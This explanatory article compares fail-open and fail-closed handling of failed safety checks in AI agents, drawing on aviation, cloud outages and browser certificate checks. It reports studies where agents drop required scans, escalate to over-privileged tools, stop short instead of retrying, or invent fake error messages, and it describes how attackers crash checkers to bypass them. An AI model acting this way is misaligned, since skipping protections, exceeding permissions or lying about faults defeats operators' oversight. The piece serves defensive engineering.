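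The fallback worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. Without the fallback, customers would have seen pages without shipping speeds. Instead, the whole website went down, along with Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which used the same database.

AWS argues that such failures are hard to prevent by testing because they can depend on many machines failing together. A bug in a fallback can also stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote the code have forgotten how it works. Gemini CLI has guards that never trigger because an earlier component turns errors into approvals, which shows how easily a failure path can stay broken. The company could make its main scanner more reliable, or let uploads fail and have the host program retry later.

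When a fallback is essential, AWS recommends using it constantly in production. A company with a backup scanner could send some of each day's files through both scanners and compare the results. Airbus similarly keeps its standby computers powered so that hidden faults show up before the computers are needed. Running the backup every day removes much of the conflict between AWS's advice and Simplex, because the backup is no longer a rarely used path.

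AWS also reduces the need for fallbacks by sending data before anyone asks for it. For example, the credentials it sends to customers' servers stay valid for many hours, so a short disruption in delivery does no harm. Because long-lived credentials are also more useful to thieves, an agent's host program could apply this idea to its upload policy instead, by keeping a local copy and relying on it only for a set time.

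### When an aircraft loses its protections

Airbus's flight computers normally prevent pilots from exceeding safe limits, for example by flying so slowly that the wings stall, but they need reliable air and motion data to do this. Three units supply that data. According to Traverse and colleagues, if only one unit is left, warnings replace the protections. If all three are lost, the controls work much like those of a conventional aircraft.

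Giving up a protection makes sense when its data can't be trusted, because a computer acting on a false speed could itself endanger the aircraft. But the crew then has to manage without the protection while handling another problem. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. According to the *Final Report* (2012) from BEA, the French accident investigation agency, the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, and the controls changed to "alternate law", a mode with fewer protections. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the system reacted as designed.

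According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable speed readings, and neither had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, their control inputs had taken the aircraft outside its safe limits. All 228 people on board died.

Airbus has since changed its aircraft to keep more automation after a failure. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2023) reports that the company has been upgrading the A320 and A330 since 2020 so that the autopilot can compensate for some sensor failures, and that more protections now remain available in alternate law. A backup system can also calculate speed from the aircraft's weight, load and angle to the airflow instead of from the usual speed measurements.

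An employee who has to approve uploads when the scanner fails is in a position somewhat like that crew's. The employee takes over without warning, has less information than usual, and may never have done the task before. The company could let employees practise by occasionally having them judge sample reports without the scanner's result. It could also give them another source of information, such as a list of the files the agent used to compile the report.

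### Where the comparison with machines weakens

The formula λT/2 applies to accidental failures, but an attacker can make a scanner fail on purpose. If a malformed file crashes the scanner, the attacker can send that file just before the upload they want to go unscanned. The scanner is then almost certain to be down when needed, however often the company tests it. Against this attack, requiring a "clean" reply protects the company better than frequent tests do. Traverse and colleagues consider their measures against accidental faults valuable against malicious ones too, in addition to ordinary security.

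An agent's possible actions are much harder to list than a valve's failure modes. If an upload tool rejects a file, the agent might attach it to an email, paste its contents into a chat or write a script that sends it. No analyst can predict every step an agent might take. A more practical approach is to start from the unwanted event, as in a fault tree. If that event is data leaving the company, analysts can list the ways it could happen and check that each one has a scan or a block.

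Simplex is the hardest of these ideas to apply to AI agents, because a language model has no simple, verified substitute. The Boeing 777 can fall back on the control laws of the 747, but no short, proven program can write the company's quarterly report. The switching rule also needs a reliable prediction of what a command will do and a way to recover afterwards. Engineers can use physics to predict how an aircraft will respond, but they have nothing comparable for office work, and the company can't take back a report that the partner has already read.

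Parts of the design can still be useful. Another of Sha's examples is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, but the pump has to be safe regardless. A small program in the office agent's host could check that the address belongs to a listed partner, that the file hasn't changed since the scan, and that the agent hasn't exceeded its daily upload limit. These checks don't require interpreting the report, but they can't establish whether the scanner was right to call the file clean.

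## When a safety check fails, should the agent continue or stop?

Small checks like these can keep working while the scanner is down, but they can't determine whether a report is confidential. The company has to decide in advance what happens to unscanned reports. Engineers disagree about this, and makers of agent software have chosen opposite defaults.

### The case for continuing

On 12 June 2025, a faulty check took down much of Google Cloud. Google's incident report is reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), on the status page of Ventrata, a customer that had problems with checkout and payments that day. Requests to Google's services depend on a program called Service Control, which checks them against policies such as quotas (limits on a customer's usage).

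Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the check region by region, but the code never ran during the release because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. When such a change came, it had blank fields that the code couldn't handle, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google copies these policies around the world within seconds, so this happened in every region.

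Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the new check within 40. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because copies of Service Control overloaded a shared database as they restarted. The affected services included Gmail, Drive, Calendar and Meet (Google, 2025). According to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, the outage also hit OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare.

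Requests stopped when the quota check failed because the check ran inside a program that so many of them needed. Google's report gives no indication that anyone chose this behaviour. Google promised to separate Service Control's functions and make them fail open, so that it can still serve requests when a check fails. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, considers this wise for a system that is a single point of failure.

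Google's plan to let checks fail open is easy to defend for quotas, since a customer who goes unchecked for an hour may use too much capacity but probably does little lasting damage. But Google's control systems also check whether a caller is authorized, and skipping that check could expose other customers' data. Google's report doesn't specify which checks will fail open.

An agent that needs several checks will stop more often than an agent that needs one. Suppose the office agent needs five checks before an upload, each available 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently. All five are available

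0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

or 99.5% of the time. One check is down for about 9 hours a year, while the set of five blocks uploads for about 44. If all five run at the same cloud provider, they will tend to fail together, and the total will be closer to 9 hours.

Brief errors also add up over a long task. If a task has 100 actions, each action needs five checks, and one request in a thousand fails, the chance that all 500 requests succeed is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. If the host program repeats each failed request once, and the second attempt fails independently of the first, the chance rises to 99.95%. The program should therefore retry a failed request before it treats the check as down, and it should use a limit or a circuit breaker so that retries don't overload the check.

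Frequent stops may also lead users to turn off an agent's protection. Cisco's *Fail modes*, which documents the agent-security program DefenseClaw, argues that disabling a developer's tool because a security service is restarting is worse than a brief gap in monitoring. In reports studied by Zhong and colleagues, some users switched off sandboxes that got in their way. A company might do the same to a scanner that stops its agent every week, leaving the agent unprotected even on days when the scanner would have worked.

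### The case for stopping

The company can send a report the next day if the agent stops, but it can't take back a confidential report that has already been sent. Attackers may also be able to choose when a check fails, as a long dispute about web browsers shows.

A website proves its identity with a certificate, which ties its name to a cryptographic key. If someone steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires. A browser can check for this through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, discussed what the browser should do if it gets no answer. It can either reject the certificate ("hard-fail") or accept it ("soft-fail").

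Langley gives several reasons why browsers used soft-fail. Networks sometimes lose requests. A hotel's Wi-Fi login page may use a certificate that the browser can't check, because the hotel blocks access to the OCSP server until the guest has logged in. And if every browser used hard-fail, an attacker could make many websites unreachable by overloading one OCSP service.

He nevertheless calls soft-fail "completely useless" for browsers. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to intercept the traffic between the victim and the website. Someone who runs a fake Wi-Fi hotspot can do this, and can also block the OCSP request. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate.

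Some attackers can intercept the website's traffic but not the OCSP request, for instance after hijacking the site's domain name. Langley argues that soft-fail doesn't stop them either. They can supply an OCSP answer issued before the revocation, since answers stay valid for days, or use their control of the domain to get a new certificate.

The PKI Consortium (2014) argued that revocation checks keep users away from compromised sites. It pointed out that issuers had revoked hundreds of thousands of certificates after Heartbleed, a software bug that could expose servers' keys. Another critic of Chrome suggested that a user could download a list of revoked certificates on a safe network and still be protected by it later on a hostile one. In ImperialViolet (2014), Langley replied that browsers wouldn't normally have the list because they prefer OCSP, which covers one certificate at a time.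 Mozilla later experimented with switching off live OCSP checks in Firefox because they didn't prevent attacks, slowed connections and raised privacy concerns.

Langley makes an exception for signed software. An attacker doesn't need to control the victim's network to email them a malicious program signed with a stolen key, so even a soft-fail check will usually reach the server and detect the revoked certificate. To prevent this, the attacker would also have to intercept the victim's traffic, which is much harder than sending an email.

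A fail-open check is most useful when the person it guards against can't make it fail. An employee who asks the office agent to upload the wrong file has no influence over the scanner, so a fail-open scanner would still catch most such mistakes. It would not stop someone who can crash the scanner first. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) shows that attackers can make an agent's safety checks unavailable. This lets them bypass a check that fails open, or halt the agent's work if the check fails closed.

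Chrome avoided part of the dilemma by sending browsers a daily list of important revocations, so they didn't need an online check each time they connected to a site. Langley also suggested requiring websites to present a recent OCSP response with their certificate. The office agent could use a similar method. The scanner would sign each "clean" result along with the file's fingerprint and an expiry time, and the upload tool would refuse any file without a valid result. If the scanner failed, files that had already passed could still go out until their results expired. New files would have to wait, so an attacker could delay work by crashing the scanner but couldn't get an unscanned file uploaded.

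### Comparing the costs

Let p be the share of actions during an outage that are harmful, H the cost of a harmful action, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Allowing an action costs pH on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)C. Blocking is cheaper when

pH > (1 − p)C, which is the same as H/C > (1 − p)/p

| Share of harmful actions (p) | Block if one harmful action costs more than |
| --- | --- |
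| 0.1% | 999 times a needless block |
| 1% | 99 times a needless block |
| 10% | 9 times a needless block |

Suppose a separate check examines the office agent's searches for attempts to open private files. With p at 0.1% and invented costs, searches and uploads come out differently:

| Action | Harm (H) | Needless block (C) | H/C | Average cost of allowing | Average cost of blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
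| Search | $200, if an employee sees a colleague's private file | $5, for finding a file by hand | 40 | $0.20 | $5 |
| Upload | $50,000, if the partner gets confidential data | $20, for a report that is an afternoon late | 2,500 | $50 | $20 |

The agent should keep searching when the search check is down but stop uploading when the scanner is down. A single setting for the whole agent will either block useful searches or allow dangerous uploads.

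The answer for searches changes if an attacker caused the outage, because the attacker will probably try to use the gap and p may be far higher than on an ordinary day. If p is 10%, allowing a search costs $20 on average and blocking it costs $4.50. The host program should therefore consider the cause of the outage where it can. Planned maintenance gives little reason to suspect an attack, but a check that crashes each time it reads one particular document is suspicious.

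Even without an attacker, p is hard to estimate. If the scanner correctly rejected 3 of the last 3,000 uploads, the best estimate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.3%. The break-even ratio could then be anywhere from about 340 to 4,800. The upload ratio of 2,500 falls inside that range, so these records aren't enough to decide whether the agent should continue or stop. They also leave out every harmful file that the scanner missed.

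The cost of blocking grows as the outage continues. By the formula, sending a report unscanned costs about $50 on average, so it becomes cheaper than blocking once the delay costs more than that. The company can also have an employee read the report first. If this takes $15 of the employee's time and the employee misses one harmful report in five, the average cost is $15 plus a fifth of $50, or $25. With these figures, waiting is cheapest until the delay costs about $25, and having an employee read the report is cheapest after that.

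Delaying the warning about a contaminated batch is harmful from the start, so an employee should read it at once. The agent shouldn't be able to skip the employee's review by declaring a report urgent, because an attacker who can plant text in the agent's sources could make any report look urgent.

Averages are a poor guide to very large losses. The formula counts a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 million the same as a certain loss of $50,000, although only the larger loss might bankrupt the company. Who bears the losses also matters. If a leaked file contains customers' medical records, the customers suffer much of the harm, while the company bears the losses from a delay, so a company that counts only its own losses will let the agent continue too often.

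### What products do by default

Vendors have made different choices, even for similar checks. Optimizely's *Input guardrails FAQ* and Algolia both describe message filters that let a message through if they can't classify it. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide* covers an agent plugin that uses Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' scanning service, and blocks by default when a scan fails. AISIX, a gateway between applications and AI models, used to allow traffic by default when a check failed but now blocks it, according to its documentation page *Guardrail Behavior*.

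| Product | What it checks | Default when the check fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algolia's guardrails | Users' messages and the agent's replies | Allow |
| Optimizely's Opal | Users' messages | Allow |
| Claude Code's hooks | Whatever the owner's script examines | Allow, in most cases |
| Cisco's DefenseClaw | Prompts and tool calls | Allow, with a warning |
| Prisma AIRS plugin | Messages and tool calls | Block |
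| AISIX | Requests, responses and tool calls | Block, since version 0.11.0 |

Algolia's filter fails open by default, which suits some of the company's own examples. If the filter times out and a shop's assistant mentions a competitor, the harm is small. But customers can also use the filter to block confidential information or planted instructions, and it fails open for those too.

Some of the failures Algolia lists, such as an expired key or a wrong model name, don't end on their own. Its test page shows an error in these cases, but in production the filter fails open silently. An expired key could therefore leave every message unchecked until someone happens to run a test. Similarly, if an owner deletes a guardrail that an Opal agent still refers to, the agent's input goes through unscreened.

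In Claude Code, a failed safety check can still let a tool call run if it returns the wrong error code, a detail that a programmer could easily miss. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes hooks as commands or other checks that run automatically at set points in the program's work. An owner can use one to inspect a tool call before it runs. According to an earlier version of the documentation, the script's exit code, the number it returns when it ends, determines whether the call goes ahead. Code 2 blocks the call, and any other error code lets it continue. Crosley stresses in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that this includes code 1.

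Code 1 is the usual sign of a general error, and a Python script that crashes normally returns it. A scanning script with a bug would therefore let through the tool calls it was meant to stop. The owner can turn every error into a block by starting the script like this:

```
python3 scan.py || exit 2
```

The part after `||` runs whenever the script ends with an error, including when its file is missing. The owner should still test what happens if the script hangs. Newer versions also have an `onFailure` setting that can make a failed hook block the action.

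DefenseClaw has separate settings for two kinds of failure. Its hooks send each prompt or tool call to an inspection service, which may be unreachable or may return an answer that the hook can't read. Cisco expects an unreachable service to be a passing problem, such as a restart. It regards an unreadable answer as probable misconfiguration, which the operator should hear about. Both kinds are open by default, and Cisco recommends these combinations:

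| Where the agent runs | Service unreachable | Answer unreadable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's laptop, build system or ordinary production | Allow | Allow |
| Strict production for one customer | Allow | Block |
| Regulated production for several customers | Block | Block |

The set-up in the middle row protects against a misconfigured inspection service but not a deliberate outage. Anyone who can crash the service or cut the connection to it can still get an action through without inspection, which may surprise an operator who wants strict protection.

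A third setting overrides the rule for unreadable answers, but only for a single terminal session. Older configuration files contain a field called `fail_mode`, which often has the value `closed`, but the scripts that enforce the rule ignore it. An operator who checks only that field will think the agent blocks actions when a check fails, but it allows them.

The Prisma AIRS plugin blocks in a different way at each stage. If a scan fails, the plugin can keep the user's message out of the conversation, replace the agent's reply with an apology, or refuse a tool call and give the failed scan as the reason. It can also record the failure as a "block" result, which later stages read.

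The plugin also doesn't let the operator combine fail-closed behaviour with its "probabilistic" mode, in which the model decides whether to request a scan. If the model skips the scan during an outage, no scan fails, so nothing triggers the block. The office agent would have the same gap if its instructions were the only thing requiring it to scan reports.

AISIX lets operators set the failure rule separately for requests and responses. When a check fails and AISIX lets the traffic through, it records the reason for the failure, such as a timeout at a particular scanning service. Operators can set an alert on these records, which makes a fail-open check much safer than Algolia's silent version. However, AISIX never screens files that pass through its file-transfer functions, and its logs don't mark those transfers as unchecked.

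AISIX's `fail_open` setting now also applies to the built-in keyword and personal-data filters. Older versions ignored the setting for these filters. If an operator had already set it to `true` for them, the filters will start letting through content that AISIX can't read after the upgrade. AISIX's documentation tells operators to look for such entries before upgrading.

### How agent programs handle bad replies

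Developers also make these choices inside the agent programs, where an operator may have no setting to change them. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, the study that found the flaw in Gemini CLI's policy check, examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent programs call a model and act on its reply. About 48% of the outputs from these calls either decide what the program does next or run as code. Of those outputs, 73% take effect without a person seeing them first.

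Code doesn't show which checks are missing, so the researchers first needed a list of the checks it should contain. They divided the work among several AI agents. One agent described what each call had to achieve. A second, which never saw the code, used that description to list the constraints the call needed. A third agent listed the constraints the code enforced, without seeing the second agent's list, and a fourth compared the two lists. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgments to check the work.

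The programs failed to meet 1,697 of the 2,699 expected constraints, or 63%. The study attributes 146 of these failures, spread over 128 calls in 30 of the 40 programs, to fail-open handling. This means that a program that should reject an invalid reply instead uses a default value or treats the failure as a normal result. The definition covers more than failed safety checks. In one case, an agent called JARVIS makes no tool call unless the model's reply contains "yes", which would be the safe choice if the question were about permission.

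Gemini CLI's policy check can deny an action only if it gets a readable reply. STORM, a program that researches and writes articles, has a check that fails open in some cases and closed in others. It asks a model whether a topic is appropriate. If the model replies, STORM rejects the topic only when the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model answers with a lower-case "no" or declines to answer. If the request to the model fails, STORM rejects the topic.

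A correct refusal also has no effect if the program ignores it. The policy engine in Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, refused a harmful click in every test run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the decision.

The researchers then examined which gaps could lead to an attack, excluding those that couldn't do harm, for instance because a later check stopped the bad value. The results for fail-open handling were much less alarming. Of the 146 cases, 23 were technically exploitable. The missing constraint was on the attack's path in only one of those 23, and enforcing it would have narrowed the attack without stopping it.

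By contrast, when a program ran an action without checking that it was one of the available actions, the attack passed through the point where the check was missing in 23 of 26 exploitable cases. Across all types of gap, the researchers exploited the programs in 38 ways, and small code changes stopped the original attack every time. Based on these results, developers would prevent more attacks by checking each proposed action against the list of available actions than by rewriting their error handling.

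But the study's attack tests covered bad replies caused by planted text or by the model's own mistakes, not outages in which someone disables the model or cuts the connection to it. The study also excluded flaws that require a non-default setting, which seems to rule out Gemini CLI's check, since users have to switch it on. The count of one in 146 is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker could do by making a check fail. The study covers only one version of each program, so developers may have fixed some of the flaws since.

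Programmers' habits may explain why so many programs fail open. The study found 479 constraints that handle errors or retry a request, but only 114 that compare a value with a permitted list or range. Continuing after an error is useful when an agent is summarizing a document, but when the error is in a policy check, continuing allows an action that the check never approved.

Gemini CLI's developers could fix much of this without making the agent stop at every error, because the policy check can already return "ask the user". It could return that whenever the model's reply is empty, unreadable or missing. If the agent is running overnight with nobody to answer, the program should refuse the action.

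## What do agents do when a protective step fails?

After a tool returns an error, the model proposes the next step. If the office agent's instructions require a scan before an upload and the scanner is down, the agent can retry the scan, tell its owner, or look for another way to deliver the report. If it uses an upload tool that works without a scan, the upload has failed open, even though no code in the host program treats an error as approval. The model chose that step and may choose differently next time.

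Ma and colleagues use the term "workflow security downgrade" for cases where an agent still pursues the original goal but drops a protection that the task required. This can happen without anyone planting an instruction or changing a tool.

### Twelve tasks with a failing protection

Ma and colleagues gave seven language models twelve tasks in a test environment with real files, uploads and databases. In four tasks, the agent had to back up the original files before changing them. Four were uploads that required a successful scan and a valid authorization, and four were database queries that required the agent to validate its access. The agents worked from skills, which are written instructions and scripts for a type of task, and nothing outside the model enforced the requirements.

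Each model tried every task three times under each of three conditions, for a total of 756 runs. The researchers judged the runs by examining the files, the uploads that arrived and the queries that ran, so an agent couldn't pass just by claiming to have scanned something.

| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Acted without a required protection | Dropped a protection after a fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
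| No faults | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 runs (3.6%) |
| Faults in the protection service | 249 | 49.4% | 41 runs (16.5%) |

A third of the runs lacked a required protection even when every service worked. Subtracting the last column from the one before it leaves about 33% in both fault conditions too, so the faults seem to have added unprotected runs to those in which agents would have skipped a check anyway. Making the scanner perfectly reliable would therefore remove only about a third of the unprotected runs in the bottom row.

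Agents dropped a protection after a fault in 50 runs across the two fault conditions, and they still completed the task in 39 of those runs. If the company checks only whether the partner received the report, it will count such runs as successes.

Faults in the protection service raised the share of unprotected runs by 58 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 28 for GPT-4o mini and 22 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other four models showed no clear increase, for different reasons. DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in all 36 of its runs with these faults. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of 36 runs it had worked without one from the start, and it finished no tasks with its protections in place.

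The 16.5% in the table is a share of all runs, including those in which the agent never called the failing service. The chance that an agent will go ahead once a check has failed could therefore be considerably higher.

The type of task may also matter. Agents dropped a protection after a fault in 2 of 21 attempts to upload a single file, 5 of 21 attempts to upload a revised file, and 6 of 21 attempts to upload a bundle made from other files. With a revised file or a bundle, an agent might reasonably think it had already dealt with the scan, but the numbers are too small to establish a pattern.

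### Clearer error messages did not solve the problem

An agent might go ahead because it misunderstands the error. Ma and colleagues tested this with four of the models in another 1,296 runs. They varied the wording of the result, the number of times the protection service failed, and whether the agent could get signed evidence of what had happened.

The wording of the service's report made little difference overall. Agents dropped a protection in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported a failure, 44 of 143 when it reported an incomplete result, and 48 of 142 when it reported that the result was unknown.

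When the result was unknown, signed evidence reduced DeepSeek Flash's downgrades from 6 in 36 runs to none. It did not help GPT-4o mini, which had 12 downgrades in 36 runs without the evidence and 13 in 34 with it. In 68 runs, agents continued with an unprotected action after a verification tool had correctly reported that the protection was missing.

Every downgrade followed a new reply that the model produced after receiving the error. The researchers therefore ruled out the possibility that an upload went out simply because the model had requested it in the same reply as the scan.

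Repeated failures made some agents more likely to give up on the protection. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped it in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once, 16 when it failed twice and 20 when it failed three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend. In one condition where the service could fail up to three times, only 11 of its 36 runs encountered the fault, and all 11 went ahead unprotected after the first failure. Retrying might have been enough to get past a brief outage, but Qwen Plus often gave up too soon to find out.

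These results come from a preprint with small samples. Each group of 36 runs is twelve tasks run three times each, and repeats of the same task tend to give similar results. Even if all 36 runs were independent, a result of 7 in 36 would be compatible with a true rate of about 10% to 35%. The study didn't test whether a more forceful system prompt would have changed the agents' behaviour.

Several of the models are old, including GPT-4o mini from 2024, but DeepSeek V4 Pro dates from 2026, so age doesn't explain all the results. The results may be hard to reproduce because the Qwen names refer to different versions over time and the researchers had to assume which version of DeepSeek Flash they were using.

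### Attaching the requirement to the upload

An instruction such as "scan, then upload" describes a sequence of steps. If the agent abandons that sequence and sends the file another way, the instruction doesn't require a scan. ARGUS, the remedy that Ma and colleagues propose, applies the requirement to the outcome, so no file may leave the company without a valid scan and authorization, whichever tool sends it.

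For the office agent, this would work as follows:

1. The company writes the requirements into a contract that the host program holds and the model can't change. If the scanner fails, the scanning requirement remains unmet.
2. When a scan succeeds, ARGUS records who requested it, the file's path, a fingerprint of its contents and the destination. A later edit therefore voids the scan.
3. The agent may propose another route, such as a second scanner. ARGUS tries the plan on copies of the files and rejects it if any step would take effect without its protection.
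4. Immediately before the real upload, ARGUS checks the file, the evidence and the authorization again.

The check can be written as a short formula. Let O be the set of requirements that the contract places on a proposed action in the current state, and E the evidence collected so far. The unmet requirements are

U = {o in O : E contains no valid evidence for o in the current state}

and the action goes ahead only if U is empty. A failed scan leaves its requirement in U but doesn't affect a valid authorization, so the agent doesn't have to start again from the beginning.

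Because ARGUS checks results, the agent can replace a broken tool with a different one. If the backup service is down, an ordinary copy command works if the copy matches the original exactly and exists before the agent changes the file. Running the same two commands in the opposite order saves the changed version instead. For database queries, ARGUS gives the agent a view that contains only the permitted rows and columns, so ARGUS doesn't have to filter out private records after the agent has read them.

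The last check is necessary because permission can change while the agent is working. Ma and colleagues compared two versions of the design in 448 scripted cases, without a language model. For each version, 112 cases involved an authorization that had expired, changed, been withdrawn or become impossible to check. The version that relied on the authorization from the start of the session rejected none of the resulting actions, while the version that checked again at the moment of action rejected all 112 and still allowed legitimate actions. In a payment test, raising a fee from 20 to 21 cancelled the earlier approval, even though the new fee was within the permitted limit.

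### What enforcement did to completion

Ma and colleagues tested ARGUS with four real models on the twelve tasks, both with working services and with a protection service that failed on its first three calls. They compared no enforcement, enforcement that only blocked unsafe actions, and enforcement that also told the agent how it could proceed safely. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 864 runs.

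Agents acted without a required protection 97 times, always in runs without enforcement. None did so in the 576 scheduled runs with enforcement. This result is weak evidence of how well ARGUS would work elsewhere, because a gate that refuses every unscanned upload will stop them all as long as its code is correct and every upload has to pass through it. The researchers themselves say a correctly placed gate should give this result. If the company forgets to register a tool that can send data, ARGUS won't protect that route.

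Protected completion, which means finishing a task with every required protection in force, gives the more informative results. Without enforcement, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 tasks when the protection service failed, but only 19 with protection. When enforcement only blocked the unsafe route, it completed nearly all of them safely. It had the same tools in both cases, so it could usually find a safe route but often didn't take one until the unsafe route was blocked.

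Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36 tasks without enforcement, only 7 of them with protection. Guidance after a blocked action improved its completion slightly over blocking alone. Two other models gained much more from the guidance:

| Model | Completed safely with blocking only | Completed safely with guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 of 35 (26%) | 21 of 33 (64%) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 28 of 36 (78%) | 35 of 35 (100%) |

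When the researchers matched the runs by task, the gain for DeepSeek Flash was 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 36. For GPT-4o mini it was 31 points, but the interval reached zero, so the improvement could be due to chance.

The most elaborate part of ARGUS, which tests recovery plans in advance, may have contributed little to these gains. It approved only 23 plans in the trial, and the agents carried out 21. Most of the benefit probably came from blocking the unsafe route and giving the agent a useful refusal. For the office agent, "This version has no valid scan; the second scanner is available" would be more useful than "Upload blocked". A company could add the block and the message to an existing upload tool without building a system to test plans.

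### Switching to a more powerful tool

An agent can also respond to an error by using more authority than its task needs. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools, any of which could complete it. Three have ordinary permissions, and the other three use more authority than the task needs, for example by using administrator rights, exposing extra data or bypassing an approval. The ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection, and the agent has five turns to finish.

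The benchmark counts a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks, and Qwen3-8B did it in 65%. GPT-5.2 did it in 53 tasks, or about 10%. It chose a powerful tool first in only 5 of those tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35, so it became more likely to use a powerful tool as errors accumulated.

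Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) ran the same tasks on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* For comparison, they also ran three small models with no tool failures. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8% of tasks when no tool failed and in 70% when each ordinary tool failed on its first call. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6% and 88%. Llama-3.1-8B showed no increase, but it often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist.

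Parkinson and colleagues also found that the benchmark's measure misses many avoidable escalations. It doesn't count a run as over-privileged if the agent tries each ordinary tool once before turning to a powerful one, even though every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Kimi K2.5 looks fairly cautious by this measure, with 18% of runs counted as over-privileged, but it eventually used a powerful tool in 87% of tasks.

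| Model | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Completed without one | Completed without one, given an instruction and labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 70.4% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 87.7% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69.1% | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 62.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 87.3% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
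| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 16.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 7.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The last column shows the results when the researchers labelled each tool with its privilege level and told the agent to use the least powerful tool that could do the task. They also advised the agent to retry at the same level before escalating.

One task, publishing an article, shows how the two measures affected Qwen3.5-397B. With neither measure, it tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels alone, it tried all three ordinary tools once and then used the same powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first ordinary tool, and it worked. On most of the models, labels alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool.

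Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but it also completed only about 20% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. Stopping is a good response to a lasting fault, but in this test a single retry would have completed the task. The instruction alone raised the share of tasks it completed without a powerful tool from 12% to 30%, a larger increase than the instruction and labels produced together.

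General safety training doesn't seem to teach this kind of restraint. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after they were trained to refuse harmful requests. The training greatly reduced harmful behaviour in both, but the share of over-privileged runs fell only from 69% to 63% in one model and rose from 50% to 61% in the other. Training aimed at reducing over-privileged runs worked better, lowering their share from 65% to 27% in Qwen3-8B with almost no loss on tests of general ability.

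The two benchmark studies used simulated tools and short tasks, and the percentages depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was over-privileged in 56% of runs in the original study but only 13% in the rerun. The agents also had permission to use the powerful tools, so choosing one was less serious than skipping a mandatory scan. Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model than Claude Sonnet 4.6, to draft the privilege labels but didn't test how it chose tools.

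The safest response to this problem is to give the office agent powerful tools only when a task needs them. An instruction to retry first takes almost no effort to add and would help most of the tested models, but even with the labels added, four of the eight used a powerful tool in more than half of the tasks.

### Invented error reports

An agent that can't complete a task may also give a false reason. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes a test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. A user threatened that the connection to the model would "die" unless the agent released some information. The agent replied three times with what looked like a Python error message, then carried on normally when the user changed approach. The researchers, who work at J.P. Morgan, say no such error had occurred. The published messages support this claim, because their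 memory addresses contain the letter "w", which isn't a hexadecimal digit.

The researchers then tried to produce similar behaviour under controlled conditions. Fixed rules stopped the agent from showing a customer's billing data, while a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. They gradually prevented the agent from responding in other ways, such as stepping out of its role or blaming company policy. In six of eight long conversations, the agent invented a technical obstacle at least once. In a separate run, it described a delayed hand-off between two computer systems, although its instructions mentioned only a loading screen.

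The agent used the correct billing data when it received the data early in a conversation, but after inventing explanations for several turns, it ignored the data and continued with those explanations. Each test was run only once, so the point at which correction stops working is uncertain.

The researchers call the inventions spontaneous, which is too strong. One level of their instructions permitted plausible explanations, and the next hinted at this kind of evasion. Each level added to the pressure, and at the second-highest, inventing an obstacle was the only response that satisfied all the rules. In 360 turns at the four lowest levels, the agent invented no obstacles, although it leaked data 62 times. The fake crash never recurred. The experiment shows that GPT-4o could invent a fault when no honest response could satisfy its instructions, but it doesn't show how often agents do this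 in ordinary use, or whether newer models do it.

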